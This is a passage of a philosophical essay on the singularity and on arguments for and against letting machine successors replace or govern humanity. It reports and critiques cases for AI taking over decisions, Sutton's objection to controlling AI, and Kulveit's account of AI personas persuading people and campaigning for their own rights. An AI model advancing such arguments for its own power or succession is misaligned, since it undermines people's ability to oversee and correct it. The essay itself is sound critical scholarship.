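Survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025, found evidence against the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading headlines about AI catastrophe increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The experiments measured opinions just after reading, so they do not show whether legislators' time and research money go to distant dangers instead of present ones.

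Both those who warn of a singularity and those who dismiss it can have a financial interest in their position. Clark spoke a month before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and The Business Times reports that the price rose 17 per cent when trading began on 19 November. The newspaper says the insiders who give such warnings may be exaggerating for relevance or funding, but may also be mistaken or right. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week, and his company sells chips that a frightened government might restrict.

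A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it, though the motive doesn't make it false. Suppose an executive has a 90 per cent chance of announcing that the singularity has begun if it has, and a 60 per cent chance if it hasn't. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it had begun should raise that estimate only to about 14 per cent after hearing the announcement. If the executive were equally likely to announce it either way, the listener should ignore the announcement and look at the data.

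The data may themselves be biased. Companies choose which results to publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. Stripe could look through hundreds of business measures and report the ones that had jumped. An honest believer can do the same without noticing, as Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions suggests. Naming the measures in advance and letting someone else score them would protect against bias from wishful thinking as well as from financial interest.

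### The sceptics' record

Sceptics were right about Simon's and Good's dates, but they have also made predictions that were badly wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Hofstadter, a leading sceptic, spent years criticising Kurzweil's forecasts, and in 2022 he still described GPT-3 as clueless about its own cluelessness. A year later he said in an interview that AI's progress had shaken some of his core beliefs and that it terrified him. Hofstadter came to think that his own reasons for confidence had been poor, though his reversal doesn't show that Kurzweil is right.

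Panels of forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI's score on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later. They expected about 13 per cent, and the score was 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on other questions, gave it 2.3 per cent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

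These misses all concern tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest, so they're weaker evidence that sceptics have underestimated AI's effect on hospitals or wages. Experts' dates for broader change also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap must come mostly from the wording.

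Sceptics can also make claims that can't be proved wrong. Once a computer does something that was supposed to need intelligence, they can decide that the task didn't need it after all, or say that the machine lacks real understanding without naming a test for it. Marcus deserves credit for avoiding this. His bet has a list of tasks and a deadline, and he says that no singularity will happen this decade. Kurzweil's deadline for human-level AI is also 2029. Both could be right, since AI might reach human level that year and go no further.

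## The case for welcoming machine successors

Most people assume that it would be a disaster if machines brought human society to an end. Some of the best-known singularity forecasters disagree, and so do a few philosophers. They don't all welcome the same thing, because "the end of human society" could mean any of four outcomes:

1. People change themselves bit by bit until nobody is biologically human. Kurzweil looks forward to this, as did the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*
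2. People survive, but machines make the important decisions. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for this.
3. People choose to have fewer and fewer children, and machines take their place. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), thinks this would be the decent thing to do.
4. Machines kill people, or take the land and energy that people need to live. None of these authors defends this, but Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, calmly expects something close to it for people who stay human too long.

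An argument for one of these outcomes may not support the others. For example, a woman who replaces her failing heart with a better artificial one hasn't agreed that machines should replace her grandchildren.

### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to become machines rather than be replaced by them. In his account, tiny devices first extend the brain's abilities and then take over more and more of its work, until the biological part hardly matters. He thinks the person survives because a person is a pattern, like the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. People already survive the constant replacement of the atoms in their bodies.

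Minsky argues that engineers should be able to replace hearts and muscles, since hearts are pumps and muscles are motors. The brain is harder, because nobody could exchange a whole brain for another and remain the same person. But he thinks the brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places, so doctors could replace one worn part at a time and let each replacement learn the old part's job.

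He also suggests that there is surprisingly little memory to preserve. Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, reviewed experiments on memory and found that people retain no more than about two bits a second, whether they are learning words, pictures or music. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, this comes to

$$2 \times 43{,}200 \times 36{,}500 \approx 3.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}$$

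or about 400 megabytes, less than a compact disc holds. The experiments counted only what people could later show that they remembered, though. They didn't measure temperament or affection, which may depend on the fine structure of the brain's hundred trillion or so connections.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that it is safer to refuse uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer and leaving the brain behind. He presents the choice as a wager, because nobody can be sure that an upload would be conscious. If it isn't, uploading is death. If it is, the person gains extra life and intelligence, but by then medicine may already offer a long and healthy life to people who keep their brains.

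Whether uploading is worth the risk depends on how much extra life it offers. Someone who expects 100 more good years and gives uploading an even chance of working should want more than 200 good years from it, and Kurzweil would offer her thousands. Someone with a month to live would risk only that month. Agar's wager against uploading therefore works only for people who value the extra centuries much less than the first one. But he is right that uploading might not work, and early volunteers couldn't settle the question, because an upload that merely imitated a dead person would also report that it felt fine.

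Replacing the brain gradually avoids a sudden break, but it might still not preserve the person. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar argues that very large improvements could cut people off from the memories and interests that made them who they were. Suppose someone keeps 95 per cent of her memories and values from one year to the next. After fifty years she has about 8 per cent left, even though no single year looks like a death. Kurzweil could answer that a four-year-old also loses nearly everything by forty, and nobody calls that dying. Adults have more to lose, however, because they have chosen careers, partners and convictions they may want to keep.

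People could also refuse to merge. When Minsky tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to think that human lives were already too long, which worried him. Informal polls are weak evidence, but if most people did refuse, how the people who had changed treated everyone else would matter a lot.

### Machines as children

Moravec expects robots to surpass people around the middle of this century and take over nearly all the necessary work. Under his plan for humans and robots to live together, governments would tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, lowering the retirement age until it approaches birth. Only humans would ever have the vote, and engineers would build the robots to enjoy serving. Anyone could become a powerful machine, but they would have to give up their legal status as a human, take a severance payment and leave Earth.

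Moravec calls this a long, comfortable retirement, with humans still in charge, but he doesn't expect it to last. In space, former humans compete with company divisions whose parent firms have failed, and both develop much faster than anything on Earth. Those that fall behind are likely to be "eaten", and their materials and useful thoughts put to someone else's purposes. He adds that humans who wait too long before joining may routinely meet the same fate.

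Moravec calls the machines "mind children" and sees nothing to mourn if they replace us. Elon University quotes him as telling the journalist Charles Platt that robots "will be a continuation of us", and would no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of their parents' generation. Minsky liked the phrase "mind children", and wrote that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

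The comparison between machines and children is partly right. People make these machines and teach them from human writing, and the machines may well outlive their makers. Good parents also accept that their children will grow up to have ideas the parents find strange.

Unlike children, who replace people who were going to die anyway, machine successors would also replace the grandchildren. If the successors ate the people who stayed behind, the family connection would be no consolation.

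Parents can also safely assume that a baby will feel pain and want company, because it has a human brain, but nobody can assume this about a machine. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems try to do what people want), has suggested that comparing machines to corporations is as fair as comparing them to children. People create corporations too, but few would be glad to leave the galaxy to an automated corporation such as PepsiCo.

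Kelly, who likes the idea of robots as children, argues on The Technium that replacement is very rare in nature. Most new species find a niche among the old ones, which is why there are about two million species. This is a good argument against treating replacement as a law of evolution. It is less reassuring about a newcomer that needs the same land and energy as existing species, since humans have wiped out many species by taking their habitat.

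### From what is likely to what is good

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks people should take pride in the machines that succeed them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why either AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably take over:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
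2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

The fourth claim is the least secure. Physicists work for politicians who don't understand their equations, and Moravec's robots are more intelligent than the voters they serve. Sutton could reply that such arrangements won't last once the gap in intelligence is enormous. He may be right, but nobody has yet seen a gap that large between people and the machines that work for them. The first claim doesn't settle much either, because governments that agree on little else have still phased out the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

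Even if all four claims are true, they show only that some kind of succession is coming. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) goes further, describing AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and concluding that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But inevitability alone is not a reason for pride. Death is inevitable, which gives people a reason to prepare for it and perhaps to make peace with it, but not to be proud of it. Sutton also says that succession could turn out well or badly, so people still have a reason to try to influence how it turns out.

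He has other reasons for pride. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks succeeding would be a great achievement. He also divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which stars, planets, life and finally designed beings appear. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, but he argues that designers understand what they make and so can change it in new ways and at new speeds.

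Today's AI doesn't fit this account very well. Developers train neural networks on huge datasets and only partly understand the result, which is closer to breeding than to design. A later stage also isn't always a better one. If bacteria outlasted every other form of life, they would be the latest stage in Earth's history but not the best.

Patel accepted Sutton's four claims but didn't share his confidence. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, so thinking of the successors as part of humanity wouldn't make it safe to give them power. He added that a Russian who was tired of the tsar might still have asked what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world, that its present state is "pretty bad", and that people should concentrate on their own goals and families instead of trying to control the far future.

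He then added that any change should be voluntary. This seems hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because people can't consent to something they have no power to refuse.

Sutton also objects to keeping AI under control. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. Bradley and Saad (2025) give this worry some support in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, where they argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard both to avoid mistreating them and to stay safe from them. Locking up or retraining a being that can suffer might well wrong it. But respecting such beings' rights doesn't require giving them control, and the risk of wronging them is at least as good a reason not to create them yet as to let them take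 over.

### Giving up control

Bentham's Bulldog wants people to live on, perhaps keeping the resources near Earth, but to leave most high-stakes decisions to AI. AI could be more virtuous than people because developers can aim for virtue, which evolution did not. It could also be much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with an intelligence explosion. It would have to meet six conditions first:

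- It has no hidden motives.
- It is good at moral philosophy.
- It is willing to change its values for good reasons.
- Its preferences are otherwise consistent.
- It is intelligent enough for the decisions in question.
- It has already made good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company.

The main argument is that moral mistakes could greatly reduce the value of the future. Some philosophers think the best world is the one with the most total happiness, even if it consists of vast numbers of barely happy lives. Others think an extra life improves the world only if it is happier than some minimum, so they could judge the first group's ideal world to be worse than an empty one. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without any moral plan would have less than a tenth of the value of a good compromise between reasonable moral views, and that the compromise would have less than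 a tenth of the value of the best possible future. The unplanned future would then have less than 1 per cent of the value of the best one.

If moral mistakes are this serious, a handover is also very dangerous. An AI that single-mindedly pursued the wrong theory could fill space with lives not worth living, while disorganised humans might only waste the opportunity. It would also be hard to check the AI's answer. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI has become better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about these questions and might choose the system that argues most persuasively.

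Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters already let other people decide for them. But voters can remove their representatives, and none of the six conditions requires that people be able to take their power back. One suggested route is to give AI systems political rights. A million AI voters, doubling in number every month, would outnumber eight billion people after 13 months, and whoever paid for the computers could decide the election.

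### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller gives the most careful argument that humanity should come to an end. It has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and the decay of old age.
3. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations if they can do so at comparatively little cost to themselves, even if this changes who will exist.
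4. Resources are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than humans do.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort.

He concludes that people should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial beings. He doesn't want anyone to use force or commit suicide, and he leaves people free to have children. If every couple had one child, the population would fall from eight billion to about eight million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. The last humans would still have the company of their artificial descendants.

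Shiller spends the most effort on the third premise. Suppose people today ruin the climate for cheap energy. Their choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. If the people born into the ruined climate have lives worth living, they can't complain that the choice made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most of us still think the choice was wrong. The best explanation seems to be that it led to less well-being than another choice would have, regardless of who enjoys it. Shiller argues that if this is a reason not to make the future worse, it is also a reason to make it better.

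This is a good argument for preferring better lives when people have to choose. The fourth premise is supposed to show that they do have to choose, and it is much weaker. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, and, as Moravec points out, machines thrive in space, where living things can't. The successors would therefore give up very little by leaving Earth to humans.

The promise not to use force creates another problem. If 99 per cent of people stopped having children, but the other 1 per cent and their descendants had three per couple, the population would grow from 80 million back to eight billion in about twelve generations. Voluntary extinction requires nearly everyone to agree, and to keep agreeing for centuries. Shiller says that a token number of humans could remain for the sake of diversity. Without coercion, his argument could probably achieve no more than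 a smaller human population.

The argument may also prove too much. If the successors learned to create beings with much better lives than their own, they would have the same reason to die out, and so would the beings they created if they could do the same. Shiller could accept this, but anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to doubt his principle.

Shiller answers some objections well. If struggle and failure make life better, designers could include the right amount, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had it. Even if medicine could remove our flaws, we would still need farmland and living space. If diversity is valuable, artificial beings could vary far more than humans do. But these replies rely on the first two premises, which assume that designers have almost complete control over the minds they make. AI companies don't have that control today. Shiller also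 concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know we had created an artificial mind.

### Whether the successors would be conscious and live well

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society that is richer and more complex than ours but has no conscious beings to benefit from it, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society even if the first machine minds were conscious. A mind might save money by handing its accounting to a program that isn't conscious, then do the same with planning and conversation. Minds that kept the more expensive conscious parts would go out of business, and eventually there could be no conscious minds left.

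Minsky thought every proof that machines can't feel assumes "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He argued that people would surely believe a machine was conscious if they saw it get stuck and try another way of thinking, as humans do. Shiller argues more cautiously that if artificial neurons did the same job as real ones, the resulting mind would act as we do, and it would be hard to deny that it had experiences.

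These are good replies to someone who thinks no machine could be conscious, but they don't show that any particular machine is. Behaviour is also weaker evidence than it was when Minsky wrote, because language models learn from human descriptions of feelings and developers can train them to claim consciousness or deny it.

Daniel Faggella, the founder of the AI research firm Emerj, uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious, and it would have to keep expanding its abilities and finding new kinds of value. Those two conditions don't seem to be enough, because a conscious successor could be miserable, and one that never stopped expanding its abilities would probably come to want resources that others were using.

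The case for welcoming machine successors depends heavily on whether they would be conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that a human future is worth 1, a future of happy, conscious machines 10, and a future of unconscious machines 0. Someone who cares only about expected value should then favour replacement whenever the chance of consciousness is above 10 per cent, which could mean accepting almost a 90 per cent chance of a future with nobody conscious in it.

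Even that person should usually wait. If the chance is 50 per cent today, replacing humanity now has an expected value of 5. If a century of research could raise the chance to 90 per cent, the expected value would rise to 9, and the delay would take up only one ten-thousandth of a future lasting a million years.

Christiano has also argued for keeping options open. He counts an AI that doesn't share our values as a good successor if he would rather put it in charge than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be at least 90 per cent as good as an aligned AI. He guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own goals would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align them. But he was very unsure, and said more thought could change the figure to zero or to more than 90 per cent.

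One candidate he considered was a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of Earth. Its members would have a history much like ours, and in their place we might hope for the same generosity. He admitted that this was an implausible way to build AI.

Christiano also warned that an AI may deserve kind treatment without having good plans for the universe. A company could design an AI to seem lovable, and people might then give power to whichever AI was best at winning their sympathy. He would treat a good successor as a backup in case alignment proves too hard.

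*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), a reply to Christiano, argues that many people dismiss unaligned AI because they imagine a machine that only wants to make paperclips. Systems that learn from human writing may well be less strange, although a system can sound human without wanting what humans want. On some utilitarian views, satisfying a machine's preferences would be good even if the machine felt nothing. Such views would give some value to Bostrom's empty society, but they are hard to believe. A chess program could be said to prefer winning, but hardly anyone thinks winning matters for the program's own sake.

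### A different reason to welcome extinction

The philosopher David Benatar would welcome a world without humans even if nothing replaced them. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument compares a person who exists with the same person never existing:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
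| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing is better as far as pain is concerned, while existing has no corresponding advantage in pleasure, because someone who never exists doesn't miss anything. So he thinks it would have been better for anyone whose life contains any pain not to have been born. He wants humanity to die out by having no more children, but he doesn't support killing anyone.

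Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Critics ask why the two should be treated differently. Benatar replies that this asymmetry explains why most people think we have a duty not to create someone who will be miserable, but no duty to create someone just because they will be happy.

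Shiller cites Benatar to support his claim that human lives are far from ideal. Shiller wants to fill the world with better lives, but Benatar would object to creating any successor that could suffer. Shiller's successors might well suffer, since he allows that a good life may need obstacles and failure. Shiller would also consider Bostrom's unconscious society a terrible waste, while Benatar would see no loss in it.

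### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment warns that people could lose influence without any machine revolt, rejects the idea of machine succession as false and dangerous. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he mostly sets aside whether the idea is true and explains why people find it attractive. He argues that it eases a tension for many people who build AI, who know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic but want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete and be used to thinking of technology as progress. Believing that humanity's replacement is noble or inevitable lets them see themselves as heroes.

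Kulveit thinks supporters built the case for machine successors from older ideas. They can draw on contempt for human cruelty, the fight against prejudice, the image of AI as our children and the belief that history has a direction. He adds that AI systems may now spread such ideas themselves, for example by claiming to be conscious to win people's protection.

This may explain some people's enthusiasm, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Kulveit notes that the same tension could lead other AI developers to decide that the risks are small. It also doesn't explain Shiller, a philosopher who published his argument five years before ChatGPT, when few people felt much pressure to justify building AI.

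Kulveit's account could be tested. He expects the tension to be strongest among people close to the development of very powerful AI. If he is right, they should be more likely than scientists in other fields to welcome succession. Researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined AI companies and again a few years later, because people who already like the idea may be more likely to join.

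He also objects that supporters of succession often defend the modest claim that some form of it might one day be good, then act as if this justified the kind that companies and governments are likely to produce if nobody prevents it. Shiller's argument is open to this misuse because it applies only to conscious successors with excellent lives whom people have freely chosen, and companies that compete to sell useful AI have little reason to ensure any of these conditions.

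Kulveit's other main objection is about who has the right to decide. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects that anyone trying to bring about succession would have to use force or trickery. A wiser humanity might one day change its mind and choose succession. But some AI personas already persuade people to give them money and campaign for their rights. If much more capable systems argued for their own succession, it would be very hard to tell whether people had agreed because the arguments were good.

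## What would be lost if human society ended

Even if the machine successors were conscious, happy and free of human cruelty, as Shiller hopes, many people would refuse to be replaced by them. Some of their reasons concern what would happen to people during the replacement. Others concern what would be missing afterwards, and these are harder to defend because nobody would be left to miss it.

### Going extinct and being extinct

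The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, including any fear, pain and early death. Being extinct is the state afterwards. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing.

Nearly everyone agrees that a violent end to human society would be terrible, but they disagree about whether the absence of people would matter in itself. That disagreement affects how they would judge an end in which nobody suffered.

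| View of a world without humans | If a disaster kills everyone | If everyone freely decides to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| The absence doesn't matter in itself | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths | Not bad |
| The absence is a further loss | Even worse than the suffering and deaths | Still bad |
| The absence is an improvement | A terrible way to reach a better state | Good, or at least better than going on |

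Torres mostly holds the first view and Benatar the third. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who held the second, compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years.

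If the end of human society would be bad because happy lives would go unlived, happy machines could make up for the loss, perhaps many times over. Anyone who rejects such successors therefore needs a reason other than the amount of future happiness. Some philosophers doubt that there is a good one. Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, criticises the usual reasons for treating human extinction as the "absolute evil".

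### Taking humanity's side

One possible reason to care about human society ending is that we are human. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) argues that this reason needs no support from an impartial point of view. He thinks there is no cosmic scale of importance, so human activities can't score badly on it. In his view, Renaissance writers assumed such a scale when they called humans splendidly important to the universe, and so did Bertrand Russell when he dwelt on how tiny they were. We try to rescue people trapped in a burning building because they are human, and this only has to imply that humans matter to us.

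The philosopher Peter Singer calls this kind of preference "speciesism" and compares it with racism and sexism. On this view, being human is no more a reason to save someone than being white is a reason to hire them. Singer would look at each individual's abilities, such as self-awareness and a sense of continuing through time. By that standard, a machine with these abilities would have as strong a claim as a person.

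Williams replies that racists rarely relied on race alone. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character, which helped keep the racists in power. People who care about humans don't need such claims. He also asks why self-awareness should matter morally if being human doesn't. If the answer is that we value it, we value human beings too, and if it is that the world is simply better for containing self-awareness, the argument again relies on a cosmic scale of value.

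Singer, a utilitarian, would answer that suffering is what ultimately matters. Williams then asks what it would be like to feel all the suffering in the world as vividly as one's own. He thinks it would be unbearable even for a few seconds, and that anyone who acted on that feeling would destroy the planet. This conclusion is hasty, because someone who also felt all the world's joy might want to preserve the planet.

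Williams's reply to the comparison with racism has a more serious gap. A racist could drop the false claims and say only that white people matter more to him. Williams points out that oppressed people can demand a justification, whereas animals can't, so how we should treat animals is a question only for us. But intelligent machines could also demand a justification.

Williams considers a similar case, in which benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies arrive and want to remove the human peculiarities that cause trouble. Some people collaborate and others resist in the name of humanity. The aliens might even conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thinks people who try to rise above every human loyalty might have to agree with the aliens, and he ends by asking, "Which side are you on?"

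*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends this position against Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who objects, among other things, that species membership is arbitrary. So is the family one is born into, but few people think they should therefore stop caring about their parents. Loyalty is a much better reason for refusing to disappear than for treating others badly. A small nation does no wrong by declining to be absorbed into a happier neighbour, though it would do wrong by enslaving the neighbour's citizens. Similarly, people might owe conscious machines decent treatment without being obliged to give up the Earth to them.

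### Projects that need a future

People also care about particular things that they expect to outlast them. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal life span but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die.

He thinks few people would be indifferent just because they would be dead by then, so people must care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few would decide whether to be upset by weighing the joy the asteroid would prevent against the torture and oppression it would also prevent. He expects most would feel "profound dismay". He argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

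Part of this dismay would be grief for loved ones who will die young. Scheffler removes that grief in a second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. According to the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*, he predicts that life would lose much of its meaning in this case too.

The reason is that many projects depend on people who come later. Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be generations away, so researchers who knew about the asteroid would have little hope of finding it in time. Even if they found it tomorrow, it would help people only briefly. Efforts to improve institutions and protect the environment face the same problem. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* reports that Scheffler thinks art, scholarship and possibly even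 food, drink and sex would lose some of their value.

Scheffler concedes that he is guessing how people would react to very strange circumstances. His guess about cancer research is convincing, but the one about food is less so, since people who know they are dying can still enjoy a meal. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston compares Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme, which pays its early investors with later investors' money. If each generation's projects got all their value from the next generation, the last generation's projects would be worthless, and so would everyone else's. Humanity will end eventually, so at least some activities must be worthwhile for their own sake.

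In the asteroid and infertility scenarios, nobody is left to take over human projects. If machines took over instead, some projects would keep their point. A mathematician could hope that machines would use her theorem, but a cancer researcher couldn't hope that they would use a cure, because machines don't get cancer. The point of a village choir or a family's yearly New Year gathering is that these people do it together, so both would be lost even if machines could sing the choir's songs better.

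Even the mathematician might be disappointed if the machines found her theorem trivial and kept it only for sentimental reasons. But human heirs abandon projects too. Medieval English monks prayed for dead patrons and expected later monks to continue forever, but Henry VIII closed the monasteries. If we can accept human heirs who may drop our projects, we can't reject machine heirs just because they may do the same. Scheffler's argument is therefore a good reason to want heirs of some kind, but it favors human heirs only for certain projects.

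### Whether the heirs would be humanity

People who agree that human extinction would be bad may mean different things by "human extinction." Torres told the AMA Journal of Ethics (2025) that many people in Silicon Valley want advanced AI to replace us but wouldn't call this human extinction. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord would include any new moral agents we create, so by these definitions humanity could survive even if every human being died.

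In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns tests such definitions with imaginary cases. If a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, the species would survive, but most of what we value about humanity would be gone. If a catastrophe left one man and one woman who could barely feed themselves, few people who worry about extinction would be reassured. These cases suggest that human abilities and achievements are what matter. But machines could have those too, and go on making discoveries and enjoying their lives. Anyone who still objects has to explain why human bodies matter.

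Her explanation, which comes from Williams, is that who writes the music matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it may not matter to the universe. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for it to end.

This goes further than kinship requires. A couple who would much rather leave their house to their daughter may still prefer to leave it to a kind stranger than to have it burn down. Including flourishing in the definition also has an odd result. If a world government made everyone miserable, Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended, although the people living under it would surely disagree and might one day overthrow it. But her conclusion doesn't depend on the definition, because people can value human beings for their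 own sake whatever they call the machines.

### Keeping what already exists

Shiller assumes that people should give up resources when others could use them to live much better lives. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. We can value something as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it has. The owner of a good painting might refuse to let an artist scrape it off the canvas to paint a better one. We can also value something because of our history with it. Cohen was fond of a worn-down eraser he had used since he became a lecturer, and he didn't want a better one. He also thinks we should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything.

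Cohen's argument is more complicated to apply to humanity because people die. Finneron-Burns notes that Egypt can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but a forest disappears unless new trees grow. Humanity is like the forest, so preserving it requires people to keep having children, who will need land and energy that the machines could have used.

The strength of the bias also matters. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) describes it as a reason to keep valuable things when the replacement would be "(somewhat)" more valuable. If a future of happy machines were worth ten times as much as a human one, someone who counted existing things at three times their ordinary value would still choose the machines. They would choose humanity only if the bias were more than tenfold, or if some things were exempt from this kind of comparison.

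Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who care only about producing the best results can explain many cases like Cohen's by counting historical significance as a kind of value. Humanity's long history would then add to its value, but a good enough replacement could still outweigh it. Quigley instead bases the bias on people's attachments to the things in their lives, which are painful to break. That pain is a good reason not to take humanity's future away from people who care about it, but the reason would disappear if they stopped caring.

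The bias does not rule out all change either. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) use it to build an argument against enhancing people, but conclude that it does not support a sweeping objection and might even favour enhancements that preserve what is valuable about us. A woman who takes a drug to keep her memory in old age, for example, is conserving an ability she already has. Cohen's argument therefore counts more heavily against replacing humanity outright than against the gradual changes Kurzweil wants.

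### When nobody is forced

For Cohen, even a peaceful, voluntary end to human society would be a loss. If every villager agreed to let their medieval church fall down, it would violate nobody's rights, but a valuable building would still be gone. That loss would give people a reason to change their minds, but it wouldn't justify forcing them to.

Finneron-Burns reached a different conclusion in 2017. She used contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it would be one that somebody could reasonably reject. She considered four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong:

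1. It would prevent many people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or early death.
4. It would cause them psychological harm.

She accepted only the third and fourth. People who are never born can't reject anything, and the loss of civilisation counts only through its effect on someone who can. So if extinction had no involuntary bad effects on anyone alive, it would not be wrong. One could still think it sad, since people are morally permitted to do many things that others will regret.

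A voluntary decline would still affect people who never agreed to it. If every couple had one child, children born after two generations would have no siblings, aunts, uncles or cousins. Machines could help raise a child, but they couldn't provide a large human family. These children would also grow up with the dismay Scheffler describes, knowing that human society was ending.

Whether this makes the decline wrong depends on the alternatives. Forcing people to have children would be a far worse imposition than leaving the next generation with fewer cousins, so a contractualist couldn't require births. She would accept a decline that happened because people really wanted fewer children, but probably not one that somebody planned for them. She could also object to a government or company that campaigned for the decline or made having children unaffordable.

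### Who could decide for everyone

If anyone creates successors to humanity, it will probably be a few companies rather than humanity as a whole. Their customers have agreed to buy a product and their shareholders want a profit, but neither group can agree to the end of human society on behalf of everyone else.

Leaving the decision to each company also makes a mistake more likely. Suppose that replacing humanity would be a disaster, and that each of ten companies has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it would be good. If they judge independently and any one of them could go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is

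$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. It arises even if every company means well.

A world vote would be better, but it might not be enough. If 90 per cent of people voted to end human society, they would overrule more than 800 million others. The losers of an ordinary election can try to reverse the result at the next one. Once this change was complete, no human voters would be left to reverse it, even if the machines turned out to be miserable or not conscious at all. A mistake would be just as permanent under lock-in, where people survive but can no longer take back power.

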